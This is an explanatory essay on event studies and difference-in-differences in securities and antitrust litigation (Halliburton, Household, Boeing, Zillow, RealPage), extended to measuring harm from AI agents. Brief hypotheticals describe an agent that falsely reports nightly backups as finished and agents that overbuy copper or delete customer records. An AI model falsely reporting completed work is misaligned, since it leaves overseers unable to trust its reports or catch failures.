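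Both cut-offs assume that the noise follows a bell curve. Halliburton's share price, like most, had more extreme days than a bell curve predicts. Averaging over many companies largely removes this problem, but that isn't possible in a study of one company on one day. Gelbach, Klick and a third economist, Eric Helland, had earlier proposed a test that doesn't assume any particular curve. The expert sorts the abnormal returns of all the ordinary days from worst to best and finds the point that separates the worst 5% from the rest. With 593 days, that point lies between the 29th and 30th worst, at -3.08%. The event day's abnormal return is significant if it is lower than that.

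This test is easy to explain to a judge or a review panel. For Anavex, an expert could count on how many of 250 earlier trading days the share trailed its expected return by more than 3.8%. If that happened on more than about a dozen days, February 9 was not unusual.

Testing several dates requires another adjustment. With six dates and a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one is about 26%, so the Halliburton trial judge demanded stronger evidence for each date. The opposite problem arises when an investor must prove both that the lie raised the price and that the correction lowered it. If neither affected the price, the chance that both would pass a 5% test is only one in 400. Fisch and colleagues would therefore relax the threshold for each date to about 22%. That seems too generous, because if the correction coincided with other bad news and the price fell sharply,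 the test of the lie would still give a false positive 22% of the time when the lie had no effect.

The noise also varies over time. If an expert assumes noise of 1% a day but a market scare has doubled it, the risk of a false alarm is about 21%, not 5%. In an unusually calm period, assuming 1% makes real effects harder to detect. Halliburton's December 4 news came at a fairly calm time, whereas almost all of the ordinary days with larger abnormal falls were in more volatile periods. Fisch and colleagues adjusted each day's return for the volatility at the time and allowed for the six dates. The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the news had no effect, fell from 0.079 to 0.030. The trial judge had found no significant reaction that day and had let investors sue as a group only over the December 7 news. Under the corrected figure, they could have done so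 over the December 4 news as well.

Changes in volatility are particularly relevant to the defence that the whole market fell. Fisch and colleagues cite research showing that share prices became more volatile in every major American downturn from 1925 to 2010. A careful expert must allow for this by requiring a larger abnormal fall before calling it significant, so the same loss is harder for an investor to show in a crash.

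### Why "not significant" does not mean "no effect"

Statistical power is the chance that a test detects an effect of a given size when the effect is real. Event studies of a single company often have very low power. Brav and Heaton (2015), in *Event Studies in Securities Litigation*, considered a share with daily noise of 1.5% and a correction that lowers its price by 2%. The standard test misses this effect 73.4% of the time, so its power is about 27%. The one-sided test raises the power only to about 38%.

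An effect on Anavex's share price would be even harder to detect. With noise of 5% a day, a one-sided test requires an abnormal fall of 8.2%. If the correction had caused a fall of 3.8%, the test would have detected it about one time in five. The true effect would have to be about 12% for the test to detect it four times in five.

An insignificant result therefore means only that ordinary noise could easily have produced the fall, and the news may also have lowered the price. Civil courts decide whether a claim is more likely true than not, which is a different question from how often noise alone would produce such a fall. Fisch and colleagues know of no court that has justified the 5% standard in terms of the legal one. They conclude that a significant result is much stronger evidence of an effect than an insignificant result is of no effect. The distinction affects who wins. In the Halliburton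 suit, the company had to show that its misstatements had not affected the price, and the judge accepted insignificant results as enough.

Low power also tends to exaggerate the effects that a test does detect. In Brav and Heaton's example, the true effect is a 2% fall, but only a measured fall of more than 2.94% counts as significant. Every significant estimate is therefore too high, and if the estimates follow a bell curve, the significant ones average about 3.9%, nearly twice the true effect. Brav and Heaton warn that this bias inflates damages. They recommend that experts report the power of their studies and that courts consider whether a detected effect is exaggerated.

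Defendants do not necessarily pay too much overall, though. Suppose courts award the measured fall when it is significant and nothing when it is not. In the same example, companies pay in about 27% of cases, and the average payment is 3.9%, about twice the 2% that the lies cost investors. Averaged over all cases, they pay roughly 1%. Dove, Heath and Heaton (2019), in *Bias-Corrected Estimation of Price Impact in Securities Litigation*, similarly conclude that estimates are biased against the defendants who face them, but that the incentive not to commit fraud is still too weak. They propose formulas for correcting the estimates, but reducing damages without also fixing the missed cases would weaken that incentive further.

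### Bundled news and lies that leave the price alone

An event study measures the market's response to everything investors learned during the window. If a company loses a lawsuit and announces a popular restructuring on the same afternoon, the change in its share price shows only the net effect. Unrelated news can make a harmless correction look costly or hide the damage from a harmful one.

A large fall in a share price does not show which piece of news caused it. Halliburton's 42.4% drop on December 7, 2001 was far beyond any statistical cut-off, but in 2008 the trial judge found that the day's announcement combined a correction of earlier statements with new bad news. The investors could not show that the correction was the more likely cause, and at that stage the judge refused to let them sue as a group. NextEra's investors may face a similar difficulty at trial, since shareholders may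 have disliked losing the utility's chief executive whatever the reason for the departure.

Experts can sometimes separate the effects of different pieces of news. Prices of widely traded shares react within minutes, so if one announcement came at ten in the morning and another at two in the afternoon, prices from within the day may show the effect of each. If a company published poor earnings at the same moment as the correction, an expert can estimate from past quarters how much its shares usually fall after an earnings miss of that size, and subtract that amount. But when two pieces of unfamiliar news come out in the same press release, an event study alone cannot separate their effects. Fisch and colleagues cite some evidence that companies take advantage of this by releasing bad news in bundles to reduce the cost of lawsuits.

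A lie can also harm investors without moving the share price on the day the company tells it. Suppose investors expect a company to earn $1.00 a share, and the company reports $1.00 when it has really lost money. The price doesn't change because the report confirms what investors expected, but an honest report would have lowered it. On November 8, 2001, Halliburton stated that it had set aside $125 million for asbestos claims and expected no serious effect on its finances. Investors alleged that this statement was false, but even if it was, it gave the market no reason to raise the price. Courts therefore let investors look for the effect on the day the lie is corrected.

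Agents can mislead their users in the same way. Suppose a firm's backups stopped in March, but its agent still reports every night that the backup has finished. Because nothing visible changed in March, an investigator who searches the firm's records for a sudden change that month will find none. The loss appears when someone tries to restore a file.

### When the news moves the benchmark

The market model treats the index as background, but news about one company can change the value of others. *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen, 2026) gives two examples. In July 2020, Intel announced delays to its next generation of chips, and its shares fell sharply while those of its competitor AMD rose. In June 2021, American regulators approved Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, and shares in Eli Lilly, which was developing a similar drug, rose along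 with Biogen's.

These spillovers bias the result in opposite directions. If AMD's gain lifts a chip index by 1% and Intel's b is 1, the model predicts a 1% rise for Intel and overstates the damage from Intel's delays by one percentage point. In Biogen's case, Lilly's gain also raises the index, so the model counts part of the good news as a general market movement and understates the benefit.

AI news may be especially likely to affect the share prices of several companies at once. In early February 2026, the AI company Anthropic released a plugin for legal work such as reviewing contracts, and shares in the publishers Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell. An expert studying a lawsuit against any one of them could not use the other two as an unaffected benchmark for that day. Johannesson and colleagues, consultants in this field, suggest leaving out affected companies, using only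 a broad market index, or checking price movements within the day. If these all give similar answers, the spillover probably had little effect on the result.

### Share prices after AI incidents

Researchers have started to apply the method to failures of AI systems, usually by averaging over many companies. In *Are companies better off with AI?*, Song, Deng and Wang (2024) studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that the companies lost value on average. Small firms lost more than large ones, and recent failures cost more than earlier ones. Failures of accuracy had the largest effect, followed by safety, privacy and fairness.

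Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024), in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, report a much larger average abnormal loss, 21.04%, at five American banks and financial firms that had AI incidents. They also report a three-day loss of 0.13% across the industry. With only five firms, one firm's collapse could account for most of the 21.04% average. A loss that large is also a reason to check what else investors learned about those firms at the time.

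Averaging over 100 unrelated incidents reduces the noise by a factor of ten, but incidents in the same week are related because the same market news affects all the companies involved. An incident can also make a share more volatile without lowering its price on average. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* corrects for both problems in data from 2012 to 2022 and, unlike earlier research, finds no statistically significant effect of cyber incidents on share prices across the market. Any average for AI incidents needs the same corrections before it can count as firm evidence.

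Even a sound estimate would measure how investors reacted, not how much harm the AI system did. In Song and colleagues' ranking, for example, failures of fairness may cost shareholders the least because the people an unfair system turns down for loans or jobs seldom have the means to make the company pay. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to companies' official disclosures and found a similar pattern, in which disclosure seemed to follow a harm only where someone could hold the company to account. The study leaves the link between incidents and share returns to later research, which could test whether the undisclosed incidents cost companies anything.

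Investors may also be reacting to something other than the incident. For corporate acquisitions, *Event Studies* reviews recent evidence that the price reaction to a deal is unrelated to later measures of the value it created. The reaction mostly reflects what the announcement reveals about the buyer. News that a company's agent has deleted customer records may likewise lower the share price because it suggests careless management, even if staff restored every record within the hour. Investors can also be wrong. Fisch and colleagues point out that event studies cannot separate a reaction to the facts from an irrational one, although a lawyer in the Halliburton case, when asked about this by Justice Samuel Alito, said they were very effective at it.

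Share prices can move after AI news even when no incident has occurred. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examines share prices around announcements about AI agents in early 2026. The sharpest falls, around February 24, were among companies whose revenues the new tools most directly threatened. These prices fell because investors revalued the businesses, not because an agent had harmed them. Trading volume also rose almost as much in the control group as among the service vendors, which suggests that the news affected the control group too.

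The loss needed for detection also grows with the size of the company. Halliburton's typical market value in the period was $17.6 billion, so the 3.08% cut-off amounts to about $540 million. An agent could cost a company of that size $50 million in a day without causing a detectable fall in its share price.

### Applying the method to an agent's own outcomes

An investigator could also apply the same calculation to measures other than share price, such as sales, error rates or orders. This would require a dated event, an outcome measure that responds quickly, a benchmark that the event does not affect, and a long, uneventful history from which to estimate what is normal. Agent incidents usually meet the requirement for a dated event better than they meet the other three.

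Logs often record an agent's actions to the second, which is more precise than any of the timings in *Anavex*. But some harms come from a long series of small decisions. If an agent miscategorises a few invoices a day for three months, there is no event day, and the gradual change will become part of the model's estimate of normal behaviour.

Few agent incidents have an outcome measure as good as a share price, which combines many people's estimates and is public within minutes. When an agent deletes a customer database, the loss emerges over weeks as overtime, refunds and cancelled contracts, and many other things happen in that time. An online shop has a better measure, because it can track completed purchases by the minute. If these drop just after an agent edits the payment page, while the number of visitors stays the same, an event study could give useful evidence that the edit caused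 the drop.

An unaffected benchmark is harder to find when many companies use the same underlying model. Suppose a faulty update makes purchasing agents at 40 cable makers overbuy copper in the same week. An investigator at one of them compares its copper inventory with the industry average, sees that everyone's inventory has risen, and blames general market conditions. The average includes the effect the investigator is looking for, so the comparison removes it. In this case, the industry-wide rise is evidence against the agent. Investigators can guard against this mistake by finding out which companies in the benchmark use the same model and excluding them.

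When this method is applied to an AI agent, the weakest point is often the lack of history. Fisch and colleagues had 593 days of Halliburton share prices, which moved in a reasonably stable relationship with those of its peers. A company may have used its agent for only six weeks, during which the vendor may have changed the model and staff may have changed the instructions. Records from before the company used the agent can still show what was normal without it. Difference-in-differences, which compares the change at firms that use an agent with the change at firms that do not, can also make up for some of the missing history.

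The method would work for the copper order in the invented example. Suppose the cable manufacturer has two years of weekly orders placed by its human buyers, and a regression on the production schedule and warehouse stock predicts each order with a typical error of 80 tonnes. For the week in question, it predicts 250 tonnes, but the agent ordered 600. The abnormal order is therefore 350 tonnes, more than four times the typical error. If none of the 104 earlier weeks came close to that, the percentile test gives the same answer. An investigator could then report with some confidence that the agent bought far more than the company's own buyers would have. The regression cannot explain why, and a corrupt stock count would produce the same figure as a bad decision.

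## Dividing a loss among causes that acted together

An event study can separate a company's own news from the market's movements. But if several things went wrong at the company at once, it gives one figure for all of them. The next step, which experts call disaggregation, is to divide the loss among those causes. Courts seldom examine this step in detail, because most shareholder suits settle before a jury hears the experts. One that did reach a jury concerned Household International, an American consumer lender.

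Judge Sykes (2015) recounts the facts of *Glickenhaus & Company v. Household International, Inc* for the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago. From 1999, Household's executives pursued rapid growth through predatory lending. More borrowers fell behind on their payments, and the company hid this by reclassifying overdue loans. It also misreported revenue from four credit-card agreements. The truth came out over the eleven months between November 15, 2001, when California sued over the lending, and October 11, 2002, when Household settled with a group of states for $484 million. Over that period its shares fell 54%, from $60.90 to $28.20. The S&P 500 fell 25% and an index of large financial companies fell 21%, so the general decline explains some of the loss but far from all of it. A jury found that 17 of the 40 statements the investors challenged were unlawful, and the trial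 judge entered a judgment for $2.46 billion.

### Two prices for the same truth

The investors' expert, Daniel Fischel, gave the jury two models. Both used the market model to predict each day's return from the two indexes. The specific-disclosure model counted only the days when major news about the fraud came out. There were 14 such events, and the shares rose on some of those days. Across all 14, the net fall beyond what the market model predicted was $7.97 a share. Fischel calculated how overpriced the share was on any earlier day by adding up the effects of all the disclosures still to come.

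Important news often reaches some traders before its official release, so the price already partly reflects it by then. Fischel's second model, the leakage model, allowed for this by counting every day of the eleven months and attributing each day's abnormal return to the truth leaking out. It gave $23.94 a share, three times as much as the first model, and the jury adopted it.

The leakage model is weak because many other things can affect a lender's share price in eleven months. If Household had lost a valued executive or closed a failing branch network, the model would have counted the market's reaction as harm from the fraud. Unrelated good news would have lowered the figure. Random daily price movements also add up. If their standard deviation was 2% (an assumption), the standard error over some 225 trading days would be about 30%. The $23.94 is 39% of the starting price, so chance alone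 could have produced a good part of it.

The defendants also objected to the jury's table, which showed no overpricing from fraud on March 22, 2001, and $23.94 the next day, when Household made the first unlawful statement. They pointed out that the share price rose only $3.40. Sykes replied that the right comparison was with the price if Household had told the truth that day. The price would then have dropped by $23.94, because that is how much it fell once the truth was known. Sykes chose the right baseline, but the reply assumes that the truth was already as bad in March 2001 as it was when it came out. The bad loans may well have kept growing in between.

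### When two causes multiply

Under the leakage model, the fraud accounts for $23.94 of the $32.70 fall, which leaves $8.76 for the market. A $60.90 share that followed the S&P 500 down by 25% would have lost about $15. Both figures can be right because they apply similar percentage declines to different starting prices. The model's result is consistent with a starting price of $36.96 without the fraud, which then fell with the market by about 24% to $28.20. The same percentage decline from the inflated price of $60.90 is $14.43.

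| | Truth comes out first | Market falls first |
|---|---|---|
| Starting price | $60.90 | $60.90 |
| Price after the first cause | $36.96 | $46.47 |
| Price after both | $28.20 | $28.20 |
| Loss from the truth | $23.94 | $18.27 |
| Loss from the market | $8.76 | $14.43 |

The two columns differ only in the order in which the causes are counted. The $5.67 that moves from one cause to the other is the market's fall on the part of the price that rested on the lie, so both causes were needed to produce it. The same problem arises in Ferrell and Saha's widget maker example, where a tariff halves the value of capacity that never existed. Sykes measures an investor's loss as the overpricing at purchase minus the overpricing at sale, which gives the investor the full $23.94. Ferrell and Saha's reading of *Dura* would exclude the $5.67 because no corrective disclosure caused it. Shapley shares, a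 method from game theory, would split it evenly between the two causes.

The difficulty disappears if the overpricing is a fixed number of dollars that does not shrink when the market falls, because revealing the truth then costs $23.94 in either order. An expert who assumes a fixed sum instead of a fixed percentage has therefore decided, perhaps without noticing, who bears the $5.67.

### Who has to account for the other news

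The defendants argued that a valid model must itself exclude all company news unrelated to the fraud. Sykes thought this might be impossible for any statistical model, and that requiring it would probably end the use of the leakage method. But if an expert could simply assert that nothing else had mattered, investors could evade *Dura* too easily.

Fischel had come close to doing that. He testified that he had looked carefully for unrelated news and that the good and bad news cancelled out, but he gave few details. The investors also had emails and reports in which Household's executives blamed the entire fall on the disclosures. One executive had predicted that the growth strategy could add "over 22 dollars a share", which is close to the leakage figure.

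The judges decided that this was not enough and set out a procedure for a new trial. The investors' expert must first explain, with reasons, why no unrelated company news contributed to the fall. The defendants must then identify significant news that could have moved the price. If they do, the investors must account for that news or use a model without the same flaw, such as the specific-disclosure model. One option is to leave the affected days out of the calculation.

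In May 2015, the judges ordered the new trial on loss causation and on which executives had "made" some of the statements. HSBC, the bank that had bought Household, settled the case for $1.575 billion in June 2016, before a second jury could apply the procedure.

The procedure gives the search for other causes to the side that knows the company best, which seems sensible. Its drawback is that the effect of any news nobody identifies is still attributed to the fraud. An investigator who adds up every shortfall against budget since a firm adopted an AI agent is also using a leakage model, and can use the same procedure. Whoever disputes the total should name the other things that went wrong, and the investigator can then recalculate without the weeks in which they happened.

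### Measuring only the wrong alleged

Household's defendants pointed out another flaw: the leakage model measured how the truth about all three bad practices affected the share price, but the first unlawful statement concerned only predatory lending. An honest statement that day would not have revealed the disguised loans or the misreported revenue. The defendants relied on *Comcast v. Behrend*, a 2013 US Supreme Court decision.

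In *Comcast*, cable subscribers alleged that the company's pricing broke antitrust law in four ways, and their expert estimated what cable would have cost without any of them. The trial judge allowed only one of the four theories to go forward for the subscribers as a group. The Supreme Court held that the expert's model could no longer support a group claim because it did not separate the damage by theory. For example, if subscribers paid $60 a month and the model estimated a lawful price of $45, the $15 difference would be the combined effect of all four practices, and the one still at issue might account for $12 of it or none.

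A damages model must therefore measure only the harm from the alleged wrong. In Household's case, the model and the alleged wrong didn't match for three trading days, until the company made another unlawful statement that covered all three practices. Sykes told the new jury to enter zero for those days unless the investors could show how much the truth about the lending was worth by itself.

Investigators can easily break the rule. If the complaint against the copper agent is that it bought a surplus, the no-agent baseline overstates the loss, because it includes the loss on copper the factory needed. The careful-human baseline fits the complaint.

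On July 20, 2026, the Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland, Virginia and neighbouring states, applied *Comcast* strictly in a suit against Boeing. Investors allege that Boeing falsely reassured them about safety after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed. In January 2024 a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight, and Boeing's shares fell 8%. Jones Day's *Fourth Circuit Reverses Class Certification in Boeing Securities Fraud Case* (2026) counts 75 statements at issue over five years, while Reuters reporter Stempel puts the number at 40.

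The trial judge had certified a class, meaning that the investors could sue as a group. Their expert had offered what the appeals judges called a "menu of options" for calculating damages later. The options were constant-dollar inflation, constant-percentage inflation, and a variable approach that he left undefined. If a share fell from $200 to $184 when the truth came out, an investor who had bought earlier at $350 would have overpaid by $16 under the constant-dollar method and by $28 under the constant-percentage method. A variable method might give almost nothing if the company had little to hide when the investor bought.

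Jones Day lists five requirements that the judges drew from *Comcast*. Investors need an actual method for measuring the loss, and it must work for the whole group and fit their account of the wrong. Its result must be a reasonable inference, not speculation, and evidence must support all of this. The Boeing investors failed on every point. Judge Quattlebaum wrote that they had offered "only a legal description of damages", in a passage quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Litigators of the Week*. The judges reversed the class certification and added that an expert's later report could not make up for the missing method.

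A method can also contradict the theory it is meant to support. Suppose investors claim that a company's reassurances misled the market only through repetition, with each one adding a little to a false impression. The overpricing should then have grown over the years, but in a constant-inflation model it is the same size from the first day.

Lawyers disagree about how broad the ruling is. Cleary Gottlieb's *Fourth Circuit Reverses Class Certification in Boeing Litigation* calls it a significant departure because *Comcast* had rarely been much of an obstacle in securities suits. The website of BFA Law, a firm that represents investors, carries the view that the decision is narrow and that other courts have repeatedly accepted the usual method, including in a separate shareholder suit against Boeing in Illinois. In September 2026, Mealey's *Investors Ask 4th Circuit To Reconsider Boeing Class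 Certification Decision* reported that the investors had asked for a rehearing.

The ruling does not decide whether Boeing's statements inflated its share price, but its requirement of an early commitment to a method is also useful outside court. The jury in Household chose between two finished models, one with three times the damages of the other. An investigator who selects a baseline after seeing what each one yields may likewise be tempted to choose it for its result, and can avoid this by writing down the method first. However, a good method may depend on internal records that an outsider obtains only later.

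### Zillow Offers and its two losses

Zillow, an American property website, publishes algorithmic estimates of home values. In 2018 it began to use its pricing expertise in Zillow Offers, a business that bought homes for cash, renovated them and resold them. Human pricing analysts set the offers with the help of an algorithm.

On August 5, 2021, Zillow announced that it had bought twice as many homes as in the previous quarter and credited its improved pricing models. Investors later sued. In the *Brief in Opposition*, their lawyers at Hagens Berman attributed the increase to Project Ketchup, a scheme under which they said managers had been adding up to 7% to the algorithm's prices since March to catch up with competitors. In October, Zillow stopped buying homes and blamed a backlog of renovations. On November 2, it announced it would close the business and cut a quarter of its workforce.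 It wrote down the homes it had bought in the third quarter by $304 million. According to Hagens Berman, it also expected to lose $240 million to $265 million on fourth-quarter purchases, for a total of up to $569 million.

That total is Zillow's loss on the homes, and the natural baseline for it is what a careful buyer would have paid. Shareholders' losses from Zillow's statements are separate and should be measured against what the share price would have been if Zillow had told the truth. Either loss could have occurred without the other, since a company can overpay for houses and be candid about it, or mislead investors about a business that then does well.

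The amounts differ too. Zillow's shares fell about 23.5% after the November 2 announcement. With some 245 million shares trading at around $87, the fall erased roughly $5 billion in market value, about nine times the highest estimate of the loss on the homes. Investors were revaluing Zillow's future as well as its houses. Most of them had also bought their shares before August, so the statements could not have led them to buy.

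### What the lawsuit left undecided

The suit covered people who bought Zillow shares between August 5 and November 2, 2021. They claimed that Zillow's statements had kept the share price from falling, not that the statements had raised it. Judge Thomas Zilly certified the class in August 2024 because Zillow had not shown that its statements left the price unaffected. The Ninth Circuit agreed in September 2025. KSL's *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action* reports that on October 5, 2026, the Supreme Court refused to hear Zillow's appeal. The refusal lets the Ninth Circuit's ruling stand without endorsing it.

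None of these decisions divided the fall in the share price among its causes. The November 2 announcement combined an admission about pricing with the closure of a major business, a write-down and mass layoffs. Zillow suggested that the closure explained most or all of the fall. Hagens Berman replied that Zillow had no evidence for this, and that a second cause would not rule out the first. The judge left other explanations of the fall to be decided at trial, which was due to start in September 2027.

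An expert would have had a hard time deciding how much of the market's reaction to the closure came from the alleged fraud. If Zillow closed the business because of pricing trouble it had concealed, the alleged fraud caused at least part of that reaction. If Zillow would have closed it anyway because house prices were too volatile, that part of the fall has little to do with what the company said in August. Zillow's lawyers maintained that the company had disclosed the risks of a venture that "simply did not work out".

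There will probably be no trial. *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action* (Stempel, 2026) reports that Zillow agreed on October 28, 2026, to pay that sum in cash, about $48 million of it from insurers, without admitting wrongdoing. A judge must approve the settlement. Hagens Berman (2026) announced that it would ask for preliminary approval, after which investors may object or opt out before a final decision. No news of an approval had appeared by early December.

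The settlement amount reflects what each side expects from a trial, so it doesn't show what caused the loss. Very different expectations can lead to the same figure. Investors who think they have a one in ten chance of winning $2 billion should be content with about $200 million, and so should investors who think they have an even chance of winning $400 million. Settling also saves both sides years of legal fees and removes a risk that worries the company's lenders and shareholders.

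### What the homes and the competitors show

The loss on the homes is more useful to someone investigating the algorithm. Zillow's chief executive said the company had been "unable to predict future pricing of homes" accurately enough to make the business safe. The investors blamed the managers' additions. They noted that Zillow's reported pricing errors ran as high as 7%, about the same as the largest additions. The similar figures suggest a link, but both are maximums and may come from different homes.

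Suppose Zillow's algorithm values a house at $400,000, managers add 5%, and Zillow buys it for $420,000 and resells it for $385,000. Ignoring costs, Zillow loses $35,000, and the simplest division assigns $20,000 to the managers and $15,000 to the algorithm's forecast. But if the owner would have refused $400,000, Zillow would not have bought the house without the managers' addition, which makes that addition a but-for cause of the entire $35,000. Records for each home, showing which offers owners had turned down before Project Ketchup, would help decide between the two answers.

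The algorithm's errors and the managers' additions also reinforced each other. Owners are most likely to accept an offer that is too high, so a company that raises all its offers buys more of the homes that its algorithm has overvalued. As a third cause, the investors alleged that Zillow had cut what it paid contractors, that many of them stopped taking its work, and that unrenovated homes piled up. Each extra month of waiting made the original price forecast less reliable.

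American house prices were still rising in late 2021, though more slowly than in the summer, so Zillow could not blame a falling market. Hagens Berman reports that when Zillow stopped buying homes in October, competitors buying in the same market declared that they remained open for business. Their continued buying is only modest evidence against an explanation based on the housing market alone, since a company can keep buying homes while losing money on them.

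Zillow's competitors did worse the next year. Mortgage rates roughly doubled in 2022, and Opendoor, the largest competitor, wrote down its homes by $573 million in the third quarter. Redfin, another property website, closed its home-buying business that November. Buying houses by algorithm was evidently risky even without Project Ketchup, and Zillow might have lost as much in 2022 if it had stayed in the business. But a rise in interest rates in 2022 cannot have caused Zillow's write-down in 2021. One can learn more about that loss by comparing what Zillow and its competitors paid for similar homes in the same cities in the summer of 2021, and what each got when it sold them.

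## Comparing those who used an automated system with those who did not

Comparing what Zillow and its competitors paid for similar homes would be a yardstick comparison, one of three methods that antitrust experts use to estimate overcharges. An overcharge is the price customers paid minus the price they would have paid if the sellers had competed. Nobody observes the competitive price, so experts estimate it from prices at other times, in other places, or both. The same methods can measure the effect of an automated system if some firms used it and others did not.

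### How experts estimate an overcharge

In an invented example, a landlord starts using pricing software to set rents, and tenants suspect that the software helps landlords avoid competing. Before the change, a flat in the landlord's building cost $1,500 a month, and a similar flat across town, whose landlord never used the software, cost $1,200. A year later, the rents are $1,800 and $1,400.

| Method | Estimated rent without the software | Overcharge |
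|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after | $1,500 | $300 |
| Yardstick | $1,400 | $400 |
| Difference-in-differences, in dollars | $1,700 | $100 |
| Difference-in-differences, in per cent | $1,750 | $50 |

The before-and-after method uses the old rent as the baseline, so it attributes the effects of everything that changed during the year, including inflation, to the software. The yardstick method uses the other building's current rent, so it attributes to the software a $300 gap that existed before anyone installed it. Difference-in-differences subtracts the other building's rent rise from this one's: ($1,800 - $1,500) - ($1,400 - $1,200) = $100. This removes the permanent differences between the buildings and any change that affected them equally.

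The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that the two rents would have risen by the same amount without the software. Nobody can test this directly, because it concerns something that did not happen. Experts usually check whether rents in the two groups moved together in the years before. That helps, but noisy data can hide a small divergence, and some other change may have caused the rents to diverge just when the software arrived.

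The expert also has to decide whether "the same amount" means the same number of dollars or the same percentage. The rent across town rose by $200, or 16.7%. Adding $200 to $1,500 gives $1,700, while adding 16.7% gives $1,750 and halves the overcharge. The two versions cannot both be right when the starting rents differ, and the best way to choose between them is to look at how the two rents moved before the change.

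### Petrol stations in Germany

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied whether pricing software raised margins, the gap between the pump price and the wholesale price, at German petrol stations. The software became widely available there in 2017. Stations did not announce when they adopted it, so the researchers looked for structural breaks, which are sudden and lasting changes in how a station set its prices. About 30% of stations showed breaks in several measures within four weeks of each other, mostly in mid-2017.

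Inferring adoption this way is risky. If a station changed its pricing because of a new manager, the researchers would count it as an adopter and attribute the manager's effect on margins to the software. The timing of the breaks makes it unlikely that new managers explain most of them, but it cannot confirm that any particular station adopted the software.

Stations may also adopt software because they expect to gain from it, so they would differ from other stations even without it. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption by the chain's headquarters as an instrumental variable, which is something that affects whether a station adopts but has no other effect on its margins. A head office does not introduce software across the country because of conditions at one station in Bremen. The instrument would fail if the head office had introduced another margin-raising policy at the same time.

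Margins rose after petrol stations adopted the software, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it, according to the abstract that Harrington (2024) quotes. This pattern is more informative than an average increase because weaker competition explains both results. Better demand prediction alone would probably have raised margins at stations with no competitors too, and a nationwide change in the petrol trade would also have raised them in towns where only some stations had adopted the software.

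### Rent-setting software

In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) collected adoption dates for pricing software in the American rental market from archived conference surveys, press releases and social media. They combined these with annual rents and occupancy rates for apartment buildings in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019 the data covered 37,216 buildings, about a quarter of which had adopted the software. Nearly all the adopters used YieldStar or Lease Rent Options (LRO), both owned by the software company RealPage from December 2017.

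Adopting buildings were newer and taller and had more luxuries, and all 20 of the largest management companies were adopters. Calder-Wang and Kim therefore compared buildings in the same city and the same quarter of its rent range. Their main comparison was between adopters and buildings that never adopted. A building that adopted in 2008 would be a poor comparison for one that adopted in 2014, because its rent would already include the software's effect.

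The effect changed direction with the economy. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, adopters charged lower rents than similar buildings and filled more of their flats. In the recovery, especially after 2013, they charged higher rents and had more vacancies. An average over the whole period could have hidden both effects.

Even the higher rents during the recovery were not necessarily overcharges. The software might have raised rents promptly as demand grew, while other landlords were slow to notice. Or it might have set rents to maximise the combined profits of all its customers, as a cartel would. In a boom, adopters would have higher rents and more vacancies under either explanation, so difference-in-differences cannot distinguish between them. The method measures the effect of having the software, but an antitrust claim needs a baseline in which landlords use the same software without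 coordinating.

Calder-Wang and Kim next compared neighbourhoods. Adopters charged more and had more empty flats where many nearby buildings used the same product, while nearby use of the rival product made no significant difference. If those neighbourhoods had been more popular, their buildings should have been fuller. Higher running costs could also explain the pattern, so Calder-Wang and Kim built a model of how renters in ten cities choose flats. They used it to test whether adopters' rents fitted better with each owner maximising its own profit or with all users of a product maximising their joint profit. Joint profit fitted better for both products from 2009 to 2017.

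The paper uses this model to estimate that coordination added about $25 a month to the rent of each affected flat in 2019. Across 4.2 million flats, that is $105 million a month. The paper gives an annual total of $1.5 billion, but twelve months at $105 million come to about $1.26 billion.

President Biden's economic advisers estimated a much larger overcharge. Like Calder-Wang and Kim, they tried to separate the effect of coordination from the software's other effects, as the White House explains in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024). The housing charity NLIHC reports their results in *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs* as $70 a month per flat and more than $3.8 billion in 2023. Those numbers imply about 4.5 million flats, so most of the disagreement is about the amount per flat. That amount seems to depend heavily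 on assumptions about coordination, since Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate rises from $25 to $53 if they assume that RealPage coordinated the customers of both products after 2017.

The baseline also depends on what counts as wrongful. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) points out that pooling landlords' data can change rents even without collusion, because each landlord then knows more about demand. That effect is part of the overcharge if sharing the data was itself unlawful, but belongs in the baseline if only collusion was unlawful.

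No court has decided between these estimates. Renters began suing RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and managers in late 2022. The US Department of Justice sued the company in August 2024 and settled in November 2025. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) cites a filing of October 15, 2026, which reports that a federal court in Tennessee has approved the renters' settlements. They cover people who rented in buildings licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025. The official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, says that the defendants deny wrongdoing and that the court has not decided who is right. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* describes a group of states that want to pursue their own antitrust case despite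 the federal settlement.

### Coding agents and software quality

Public software projects are good for studying AI agents because their records show every change and often who or what made it. In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) studied projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. They dated adoption from the first month in which a known coding agent submitted a pull request (a proposed change to the code). They matched each adopter with up to three projects that used the same programming language and had a similar history of activity, then applied difference-in-differences to monthly data.

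They analysed 401 projects where the agent was the first visible AI tool separately from another 117 where developers had already been using an AI code editor, which suggests code while a person types. Two of the outcomes concern quality: warnings from software that scans code for likely problems, and cognitive complexity, a score for how hard the code is to follow.

| Average change after adoption | Agent was the first AI tool | AI editor came first |
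|---|---|---|
| Commits (saved changes) | +36% | +3% (not significant) |
| Lines of code added | +77% | -6% (not significant) |
| Warnings | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Cognitive complexity | +35% | +43% |

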